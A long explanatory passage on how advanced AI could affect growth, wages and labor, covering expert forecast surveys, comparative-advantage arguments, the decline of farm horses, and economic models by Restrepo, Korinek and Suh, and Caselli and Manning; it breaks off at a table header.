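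If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and 55% of adults to be in the labor force (working or looking for work) in 2050, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025. Karger and colleagues give 80% intervals of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation, each running from the median of the economists' low estimates to the median of their high ones.

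| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth, late 2040s, if progress is rapid | Labor force participation, 2050, if progress is rapid | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 62% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Accurate forecasters | 55% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 59% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

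Pooling the economists' forecasts with the AI experts' raises the median growth forecast to about 4% and leaves the participation forecast at 55%. The 4% in the paper's abstract is this pooled figure, not the economists' own.

These changes are large, but they wouldn't end human work. Economists also expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so about 52% of adults would have jobs in 2050, down from about 60% in early 2025. They expect the labor share in nonfarm businesses to fall from about 55% to 45%, but the median household's income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 after adjusting for inflation.

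Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in this scenario. They compare participation in 2050 under rapid progress (55.0%) with participation under slow progress (59.2%). The gap of 4.2 percentage points among 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which they round down. This group could include both people who retired early and comfortably and people who gave up looking for work, because the participation rate doesn't separate the two.

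Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expects annual economic growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s and labor force participation of 58.3% in 2050. Rapid AI progress therefore adds only one percentage point to the median growth forecast. Economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that firms took to benefit from electricity and computers, to aging populations, and to shortages of energy and chips. No group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some models of advanced AI produce.

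### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its progress comes from splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Imagine drawing one forecast at random in three steps. You pick a scenario (rapid, or slow and moderate combined), then an economist, then a value from the range that this economist thinks possible in that scenario. The results of many such draws vary for four reasons, and the shares add up to 100% apart from rounding:

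| Why the economists' forecasts vary | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what would happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

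Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects is roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress.

The method could have given the opposite answer. Karger and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one forecaster sees a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another sees a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2% to 2.4%. In this example, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 11% of the total.

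In the real survey that last figure is tiny, partly because economists think rapid progress would add little to growth by 2030. If they expect it to add one percentage point, two economists whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by 10 points will differ by only 0.1 points in their growth forecasts. If they expected it to add 20 points, the same disagreement would move their forecasts 2 points apart. The finding therefore holds for people who expect modest effects, as this panel mostly does, but may not hold for people who expect explosive ones.

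Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, but the effect is small. Economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points in 2030, which on a rough calculation accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points in the table. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem, which is that two people may picture different machines when they read the same scenario. They think this matters little, because respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robots.

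The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion after comparing published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025): "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Among the forecasts he compared, Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is one of the lowest. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed in their main AGI scenario that machines could do every task within twenty years, and got 18% annual growth and an 85% fall in wages. Each side could accept the other's calculations and still disagree about what AI will be able to do.

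But a published model doesn't always reflect what its author believes. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of a model that projects 30% annual growth by 2035, saying that he does not personally expect such growth in the next ten years. People who build models choose assumptions to explore, so their results can differ much more than their beliefs do. Karger and colleagues asked people directly what they believed, so their results are better evidence of economists' opinions, while Cunningham's comparison is more useful for understanding why the published numbers differ by a factor of hundreds.

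In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He then concluded that "things would go bananas." If a specialist can take that long to consider the question, some respondents who read the rapid scenario in the middle of an eight-hour questionnaire may have been picturing a better version of today's software.

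### What a survey of experts can establish

Survey answers can depend on how the questions are asked. Karger and colleagues showed respondents charts of past growth and participation next to the questions, and they suspect that this pulled the answers toward the historical average. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. This weighting lowered the economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%.

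Medians don't show what large minorities of experts expected. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress. In February 2026 a separate panel answered a shortened version of the survey, and a quarter of its 51 computer scientists expected participation of 30% or less by 2050 if progress was rapid. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the panel's growth forecast for 2030 in that scenario was about the same (3.0%, compared with 3.3%).

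Smaller polls are just as divided. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists, himself included. All expected AI to raise productivity, but five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. Acemoglu was among the five, even though he doubts that AI will do much for growth.

None of these groups has a record of predicting events like AGI, because no such event has happened. Most of the accurate forecasters in the Karger survey qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. That shows skill at weighing evidence about familiar kinds of events, and nobody knows how much of that skill applies to AGI.

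Karger and colleagues plan to compare the survey's answers for 2030 with official statistics to see which group came closest. The median economist expects unemployment of 5% in 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within five years. According to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030. These forecasts are too far apart to all be accurate, although Amodei said only that such a rise was possible.

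Smaller differences will be hard to score. Economists expect participation in 2030 to be 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. It fell by 3.2 points in two months at the start of the pandemic, so a badly timed recession could hide the difference. Only one scenario can come true, and the economists put the chance that it won't be the rapid one at 86%. In that case, nobody will be able to score their forecasts for rapid progress. Even perfectly accurate forecasts for 2030 would leave the question of work after AGI open, because the survey didn't ask about machines that can do everything.

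### Korinek, Autor and Gimbel

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, David Autor of MIT and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale disagree less in their own statements than one might expect, though they are often set against each other in this debate. The Wall Street Journal interviewed all three for a single article in June 2026, according to MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026).

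Korinek told Clearer Thinking that the Industrial Revolution moved the economy from land to labor, and that AI could now move it from labor to capital. If machines do replace workers, he expects labor's share of income to shrink considerably and thinks growth might reach double digits. He estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, so growth that fast would require capable robots as well as software. Three years earlier, he had predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. He says he changed his forecast because AI systems have improved so quickly, but he doesn't yet have final numbers from his new model.

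In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, "AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class," Autor argued that AI could let people without elite training take on work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts, much as nurse practitioners already do some of what only doctors used to do. He stressed that this was a possibility, not a forecast, and said it would depend on how people design and use the technology.

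Gimbel mostly declines to predict. She and her colleagues wrote that anxiety about AI's effect on today's labor market "remains largely speculative," as Charter reports, and that they could not determine the future from their data. She told a reporter that the pressing question about the technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?", according to the Oman Observer.

| | Kind of claim | Period | What would count against it |
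|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Conditional: if machines can replace workers, labor's share shrinks | Once AI and robots can do most work | Such machines in wide use while labor's share holds up |
| Autor | Possible: AI could spread expert work to more people | The coming decades | Evidence that AI tools cannot help less-trained workers do expert tasks |
| Gimbel | Description: effects on jobs are small so far | The present and the transition | Evidence that AI has already cost many jobs |

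All three could be right. AI may have had little effect on employment so far, may help nurses and paralegals do more skilled work for some years, and may then replace them. Tawil sorts participants in the debate by when they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and by how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. He places Korinek among the "alarmed" and Autor, with an asterisk, among the "excited."

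Autor's and Korinek's work differs most on job creation. Autor and his colleagues found that most people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Throughout that period, new occupations drew on skills that machines lacked. Korinek is asking about machines that could learn a new occupation as soon as somebody invented it.

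## Does comparative advantage guarantee people a living?

After AGI, people might no longer be the best at anything. Many economists think people could still find work, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by spending time on it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noah Smith, 2024) uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from much more valuable deals.

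### What Ricardo's argument guarantees

David Ricardo used this idea to explain trade between countries. In an example from his chapter *On Foreign Trade*, England needs 100 workers for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. If each country makes both goods, the work takes 390 years of labor in total, but making the same goods takes only 360 if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine.

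Comparative advantage works the same way between a person and a machine. Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can make 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI system gives up 2 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. Total output is therefore highest if the person does repairs, even though the AI system does them 25 times as fast. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool that illustrates this, but he acknowledged that comparative advantage alone would not ensure that people do well.

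The example also shows how much the person could earn. If there are more repairs than people can handle, AI systems will do the rest, and competition will set the price of a repair at 2 designs. The person's hour of repairs is then worth 4 designs, four times what she could make by designing. An AI system's hour is worth 100 designs, so she earns 4% as much. Her hour replaces 2.4 minutes of machine time, and nobody will pay her more than that time costs. She can earn $40 an hour if an AI system rents for $1,000 an hour, but only 4 cents if it rents for $1. Restrepo finds the same pattern in a model of a whole economy, where wages approach the value of the compute that would replace the work.

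Ricardo's argument does guarantee that trade leaves people no worse off than they would be without it. The person in the example can always go back to making 1 design an hour for herself. A farmer with enough land could live that way, but most people today own no farmland and could not feed themselves without trading. They could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to the writer David Oks, objects that comparative advantage doesn't let us predict how much people will earn, how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

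### Competing for the same materials

Ricardo wrote that the exchange in his example could not happen within a single country, because investors would move their money to wherever production was cheapest. He thought English investors, and consumers in both countries, would gain if English capital and workers moved to Portugal so that it made both the cloth and the wine. England kept its cloth industry only because people disliked leaving home or trusting their money to a foreign government. No such reluctance protects human workers from AI systems in the same town, which would use the same land, energy and investment.

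Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living if they have to compete with AI systems for raw material. Suppose a person can turn one unit of material into 1 paperclip or 2 staples, and an AI system can turn it into 3 paperclips or 3 staples. The person gives up half a paperclip for each staple she makes, while the AI system gives up a whole one, so she has a comparative advantage in staples. But AI owners can get 3 staples from each unit of material, so competition among them pushes its price up toward 3 staples. Once the price passes 2 staples, no employer could profit from hiring her, even for no wage, because she makes only 2 staples from each unit. She would then have no wage to buy the unit of material she needs each day to survive.

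This happens only if there are enough AI systems to use up the material. Suppose 1,000 units are available each day. Ten AI systems each process 24 units a day and need one more for upkeep, so together they use 250. Fifty people each process eight units and consume one, which uses another 450. The other 300 go unused, so material is almost free and people keep nearly everything they make. But if building an AI system takes only one unit of material, owners can build thirty more with 30 units, and the forty systems together could use all 1,000 units a day.

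### Barnett's argument about land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a more general version of this argument, treating AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. In the short run, ordinary capital could be the scarce input. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the US railroad network would take enormous planning and many permits. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with an exponent of 0.6 on labor, if the number of workers grew a hundredfold and capital stayed the same, each worker would earn 84% less. Barnett doesn't put much weight on this version, because AGI would also help to build factories and invent better technology.

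In the long run, the scarce inputs are fixed factors such as land and energy. In the earlier example, where land has an exponent of 0.1, multiplying both workers and machines by 1,000 would halve the wage, and technology that doubled output would restore it. So wages could rise as long as technology improved quickly enough. Barnett expects this to end because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, adding AI workers would lower wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

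In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below what people need to eat, because workers who starve die and employers have to pay more for those who remain. AGI would remove that limit, because employers could replace the missing people with machines. The lowest possible wage would then depend on what a machine needs to keep running. If a machine could do someone's job on 20 watts, including the energy for making its hardware, competition could push pay down to the price of 20 watts, but a person needs about 100 watts of food.

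The model shows how wages could fall below subsistence, but Barnett's probabilities that they will, about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, don't come from it. He calls the first figure somewhat low because he is tentatively optimistic that new technology will keep raising the value of human work. The second is harder to justify from physical limits alone, since limits that take thousands of years to reach are weak evidence about the next hundred. In the example above, if technology stood still, wages would fall by 90% only after the number of workers and machines had grown ten-billion-fold. If land had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.1, growth of about 2,000-fold would be enough. The timing is therefore very sensitive to how strongly production depends on land, and to whether AGI could compress centuries of growth and invention into decades.

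One objection to Barnett is that AI should count as capital, and capital has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. The power loom replaced weavers, but somebody still had to operate it. This is a good reason to expect wages to rise while machines still need people, but not once AGI can also do the operator's job. Another objection is that a civilization at the limits of physics would be so rich that nobody would need a wage. That objection is about whether people would have enough income, while Barnett's claim is only about wages.

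In his essay "AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless," Maxwell Tabarrok notes that less-skilled workers have spent three centuries competing with a fast-growing number of more capable people, and their incomes rose. He later added that AI would not replace people equally well at every task. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2 rather than infinite.

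But the AI system in the design example is not a perfect substitute either. It is 100 times as productive as a person at designing and only 25 times as productive at repairing. This unevenness lets the person earn 4% of the price of machine time instead of 1%, but she still can't live on that if machine time is cheap enough. The history of less-skilled workers also differs from the AI case in an important way, because each new human competitor took about twenty years to raise and train, and had to earn enough to eat. Tabarrok accepts that high wages are not guaranteed, and describes his argument as plausible and supported by history, not as a mathematical deduction.

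### Would machine time stay expensive?

Smith's optimism depends on machine time staying expensive. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. But the same computing capacity could do $2,000 of engineering work, so using it for medicine would be wasteful. The patient sees the human doctor, who can charge up to $200 even though the AI is five times better.

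This result depends heavily on the $2,000. If engineers had all the computing capacity they could use, and the capacity for one appointment was worth only $50 in its next best use, an AI appointment would cost about $50. The patient would get $1,000 of care and come out $950 ahead. A human doctor offering $200 of care could not compete even if she worked for free. With these numbers, she can earn money as a doctor only if the computing capacity for an appointment costs more than $800.

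Smith replies that no amount of computing capacity would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of AI's best uses therefore keeps rising. The value of the best uses may keep rising, but the price of computing capacity depends on the least valuable use that somebody still pays for. An AI system that does $1 million worth of research in an hour will still rent for $1 an hour if there are enough spare systems like it.

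AI systems can also be copied, unlike the venture capitalist in Smith's other example. He needs a secretary because there is only one of him. If he could run a copy of himself for less than the secretary's wage, he would have the copy do the typing. Each AI copy needs its own computer, so the number of AI workers would be limited. But it could increase as fast as factories could make the hardware, whereas a human worker takes twenty years to grow up.

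Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, describes the problem as a conflict between principles that economists usually trust:

- **Added labor finds valuable work.** When the population grows, people find new things to do, so labor keeps its value.
- **Mass production makes goods cheap.** When demand for a product grows, manufacturers make more of it and learn to make it at lower cost.

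AGI would be both labor and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that the chips, electricity and robots that make up an AI worker should stay expensive, because there will always be more valuable work for them, while the second implies that they should become cheap. People can keep well-paid work if these inputs stay expensive, but will have to compete with AI on price if they become cheap. Based on how much calculation a human brain does, Byrnes guesses that AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices.

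The price at any time depends on whether the supply of AI workers or the demand for them is growing faster. Suppose an AI worker costs $10,000 to build and earns its owner $50,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvests the profit can buy five more, so the number of AI workers could grow sixfold in a year. Demand for their work would have to grow as fast to keep each one earning $50,000. Byrnes concludes that if both principles held, the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. He calls the problem a trilemma because this conflicts with a third principle, that economies never grow that fast.

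A reader objected that a price can be high by one measure and low by another, since a chip might be worth a lot of rice and still cost a shrinking fraction of a fast-growing economy. This weakens the contradiction, but to know whether people can live on their wages, we have to measure prices in things like rice and rent. By that measure, machine time cannot be both expensive enough to protect human wages and cheap enough to undercut them.

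People's pay could also rise before it falls. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* presents a simple simulation with assumed costs and demand. In one scenario, employment is 28% below its baseline by 2030 and simpler work is under pressure, but wages for more demanding work rise because AI creates demand for it. By 2040 the economy does 4.5 times as much work, but that is not enough to keep wages high, even in jobs where people still have an advantage. Rising pay in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that pay will stay high.

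Anyone who expects scarce AI to protect wages has to accept explosive growth or explain why manufacturers would stop building more of it. Smith offers an explanation in a 2026 introduction to his essay. He writes that he had argued only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, and that they could last if something limited AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, because people don't need chips to live, but a shortage of energy would also limit people, who need it for food, heating and transport. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water while nearby households sometimes run short.

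Smith thinks chips might remain the tighter limit because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. But computing capacity can become cheaper if each new factory makes much more of it than the last. Smith therefore also suggests laws to limit how much land and energy data centers use. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that people's livelihoods would then depend on politics, since comparative advantage would not protect them without those laws.

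Newman also points out that explaining a job to a person can take longer than an AI system would need to do it. In the design example, an hour of human repairs saved 2.4 minutes of machine time. If giving instructions and checking the work took 3 minutes of machine time, hiring the person would lose money at any wage, however expensive machine time was.

### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, and most of them lost their work. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) recounts that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of horses and mules on farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. From 1920 to 1954, the number of tractors grew from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Factories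 could make as many tractors as farmers would buy, so tractors did not stay scarce enough to leave the remaining work to horses.

Earlier machines had increased demand for horses overall. Tim H's *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A 1915 booklet for selling tractors still reassured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

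Tim H uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not save horses. A horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons over one mile, or the equivalent). A tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. On a farm with three acres to plow, if the horse plows one, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day. If feed and stabling cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

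Cheaper feed did not close this gap. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed a stable, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and Tim H suspects these costs did not fall nearly as much. Smith also blames the high price of land for stables in cities and the human effort of looking after horses. People could face the same problem if AI made food and clothing cheap while land and housing became more expensive.

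The decline took decades. In 1940 there was only one tractor for every four farms, and in 1954, 17% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Many of these were small cotton and tobacco farms, where a tractor cost too much for the little work it would do. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Horses still did a few tasks that suited them, such as pulling planters, but there was not enough of this work to justify keeping millions of horses.

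*Technological Progress Anxiety*, published by the think tank Equitable Growth, applies the usual reassurance about human jobs to horses. The reassurance is that machines make goods cheaper, so customers can spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers. In 1920, someone could have used the same reasoning to predict that horses would always find enough work to pay for their oats. That prediction would have failed, so the argument needs a further premise about how people differ from horses.

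### How people differ from horses

Albrecht argues that horses basically had one job, while people can move into any of thousands of activities as spending shifts. Demand for human labor would disappear completely only if nobody spent any money on anything that took human work at any stage, from design to delivery. If AI took over 85% of spending and human pay made up at least 30% of the cost of everything else, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

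But people can lose their livelihoods long before demand for their work falls to zero. If labor's share of income fell from about 55% to 4.5%, output per worker would have to grow about twelvefold just to keep the average wage unchanged. Retraining would help people less if AGI could learn the new jobs too. Albrecht accepts that if AI became a perfect substitute for human labor, employers would use only AI if it were at all cheaper. He doubts that this will happen across the whole economy, so he disagrees with the pessimists largely about what AI will be able to do and what people will want to buy.

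People can also own capital and vote. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out that horses could not own capital, so they could live only on the value of their work. In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2015) quotes a passage saying that people can also vote for policies to avoid the horse's fate, though capital ownership is very uneven and has become more so.

These differences are important, but they could protect people's incomes without protecting their wages. Farmers decided how many horses to keep by comparing the value of the horses' work with the cost of their upkeep. If horses had owned the tractors, or could have voted to tax them, they could have lived on that income without working.

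## What do economic models say if machines can do every task?

Because of comparative advantage, people can always undercut a machine at some price, but that price depends on what the machine's time is worth. Working out that value requires a model of the whole economy, including how much computing capacity exists and what else it could do. Economists have built several such models, and wages rise forever in some and collapse in others. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* surveys them and concludes that projections of output after AGI are "radically assumption-sensitive."

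### Restrepo's model of people and compute

Restrepo describes the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People and computers can both do each kind, and their contributions add up:

work done = work by people + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one person)

If replacing one bookkeeper takes 1,000 units of compute, 5,000 units add as much bookkeeping as five more bookkeepers would.

His results depend on two assumptions, that a finite but possibly enormous amount of compute can replace a person in every kind of work and that the economy's compute grows without limit. If customers prefer a human therapist, for example, he treats this as raising the amount of compute needed, because he thinks a good enough machine would win them over. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

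Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science and keeping order, has to grow or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. Output can keep growing even if the amount of supplementary work is fixed and its price stays below some limit. He suggests that this group includes arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economists' work, but adds that which work belongs in each group depends on what people in the future want.

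He proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the power grid. As compute grew, everything else would grow with it, and the shortage of maintenance workers would push their pay up without limit. Eventually compute would be cheaper, since a finite amount can do the job. People might keep maintaining the grid alongside machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

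Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee that humans and machines would each specialize, although many people think it does. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price, because the smaller one can't make enough of either good to supply both partners.

### How output becomes a sum

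Suppose an economy's output is √(planning × building). Each of its 100 people can do one unit of either task. Computers can plan, using 1 unit of compute per unit of planning, but they can't build. With 10,000 units of compute, the computers do all the planning and the people do all the building, so output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. The production function is Cobb-Douglas with exponents of one half, so workers get half of output, or 5 each.

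Then engineers find a way for machines to build, using 4 units of compute per unit of building. Each builder now does the work of 4 units of compute, so the economy has the equivalent of 10,000 + 400 = 10,400 units. The best plan is to use half of these for each kind of work. That yields 5,200 units of planning and 1,300 of building, and output rises to 2,600. The formula for output is now a sum:

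output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × people)

If everyone stopped working, output would fall only from 2,600 to 2,500. Each unit of compute adds ¼ to output, and four units can replace a builder, so no builder can earn more than 4 × ¼ = 1. The wage has fallen from 5 to 1, and the labor share from 50% to 3.8%. If compute grows another hundredfold, output reaches about 250,000, but the wage stays at 1 and the labor share falls to 0.04%.

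Restrepo proves that output turns into a sum like this in any economy that meets his assumptions:

output = A × (compute + human compute) + supplementary output

Here A is the output from one unit of compute (¼ in the example). Human compute is the compute needed to replace the people who compete with machines, counting each person at the task where replacing them would take the most compute. Supplementary output comes from people whose most valuable work is work that machines don't do.

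In this model, wages stay above zero because the price of machine time stops falling at A. It stops there because, with constant returns, each additional unit of compute adds the same amount of output.

In this example, people earn more the harder their best work is for machines compared with other work. If machines became as good at building as at planning, the wage would fall from 1 to ½. If they became ten times as efficient at both, the wage would still be 1, because each unit of compute would produce ten times as much but a person would replace only a tenth as many units.

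Some people may keep jobs that machines never take, but their wages are still capped. Suppose the compute needed to replace a potter for a year could produce $30,000 of other goods. Nobody will automate pottery while potters earn $20,000, but if demand for pots raised their pay to $30,000, machines would start making pots too. Restrepo concludes that supplementary work could offer people stable jobs, but not steadily rising wages. The model has no separate prices for food or rent, so it doesn't show that people could live on these wages.

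### Do workers gain or lose?

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If they weren't, some workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. But "before" in this proof means an economy with no compute. In that economy, the 100 people in the example would split evenly between planning and building, produce 50 and earn ½ each. AGI doubles that wage to 1, which is still less than the 5 that people earned just before machines learned to build. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object, in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, that Restrepo compares no automation with full automation. They think it unclear whether workers would gain if the economy started from today's partial automation.

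The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for any other scarce resource, such as land. He thinks the harm to workers would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Wages could reach the same final level smoothly or through a crash. Suppose engineers in the example had always known how to make machines build. The wage would have risen to 1 when compute reached 400 units, and a builder would then have cost as much as the compute to replace her. After that, machines would have done some of the building, and the wage would have stayed at 1. Because the discovery came only at 10,000 units of compute, the wage rose to 5 and then fell by 80%. Restrepo likewise finds that wages change gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation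 back, but can jump up or down if a lack of know-how does. High pay just before AGI could therefore be a temporary premium for work that machines can't do yet.

### How fast the labor share could fall

According to Restrepo, once machines do all bottleneck work, the labor share can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁷ operations per second and there are 5 billion workers, human compute totals 5 × 10²⁶ operations per second.

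| Machine compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labor share |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 9% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1% |

Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. If that capacity doubled every year, it would reach the level in the table's first row in about 19 years and the level in the last row seven years later. If the estimate for the brain were ten times higher or lower, these dates would move by a little over three years. The formula doesn't apply to today's labor share, because machines can't yet do most bottleneck work.

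The brain figure is only a stand-in for the compute a job would take. Better algorithms could reduce that compute, and human compute would shrink accordingly. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

Thompson and colleagues doubt, however, that compute will keep growing exponentially. Yearly performance gains for ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The specialized chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. They also cite a study of visual tasks that machines can already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing early enough, the economy might never reach the state that Restrepo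 describes.

But his conclusions may not require machines that can do everything. Thompson and colleagues show that output could grow without limit even if machines did only some kinds of work, provided the rest were supplementary. Their example is athletes, whom customers may never want machines to replace.

### Why technology usually raises the average wage

In the planning example, better computers raised wages while only people could build. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves more generally that better technology raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting cheaper.

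The theorem assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets and an interest rate that technology doesn't change. It also assumes that consumers divide their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have fully adjusted to their technology, so the theorem doesn't cover the transition.

Suppose investors need 10% a year on the value of their machines to cover interest and wear. An economy with machines worth 300 produces 100 a year, of which investors get 30 and workers get 70. A new technology raises output to 120 with the same machines. Competition among investors keeps their income at 30, so workers get 90. Investors may then build more machines, but only until the last one earns 10%. Each new machine adds enough output to cover its own 10%, so workers' income doesn't fall.

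Caselli and Manning also prove that at least one type of worker must gain from any new technology, and that all types gain if people can move freely between occupations. In the journal version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they write, slightly more cautiously, that new technology is "unlikely" to lower everyone's wages. They stress that most workers could lose even if the average wage rises, and that there could be no demand at all for some types of labor.

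In these results, workers collect the gains because labor is the only input that investors can't produce, which would no longer be true with AGI. Caselli and Manning write that if people could build robots as good as workers, competition would drive wages and the prices of all goods to zero. They call this "total abundance" and say that their method isn't well suited to it. If the wage and all prices are zero, the theorem can't be used to work out how much the wage would buy, so it doesn't apply to AGI.

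### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years before machines can do every task. It divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine would need to do them. The list of tasks never changes, so new occupations are only new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, combines tasks such as reading an answer and deciding whether to try again. Machines can do all tasks below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

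Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for every worker, and each unit can do as much as a person in any automated task. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest level when machines can do 91% of tasks and the other 9% still need people.

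Investors can counteract this by building more capital, which makes labor scarce again. The outcome depends on which grows faster, automation or capital. Suppose the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage every year and never reaches zero. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and their formulas give these results:

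| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Wages in the long run | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
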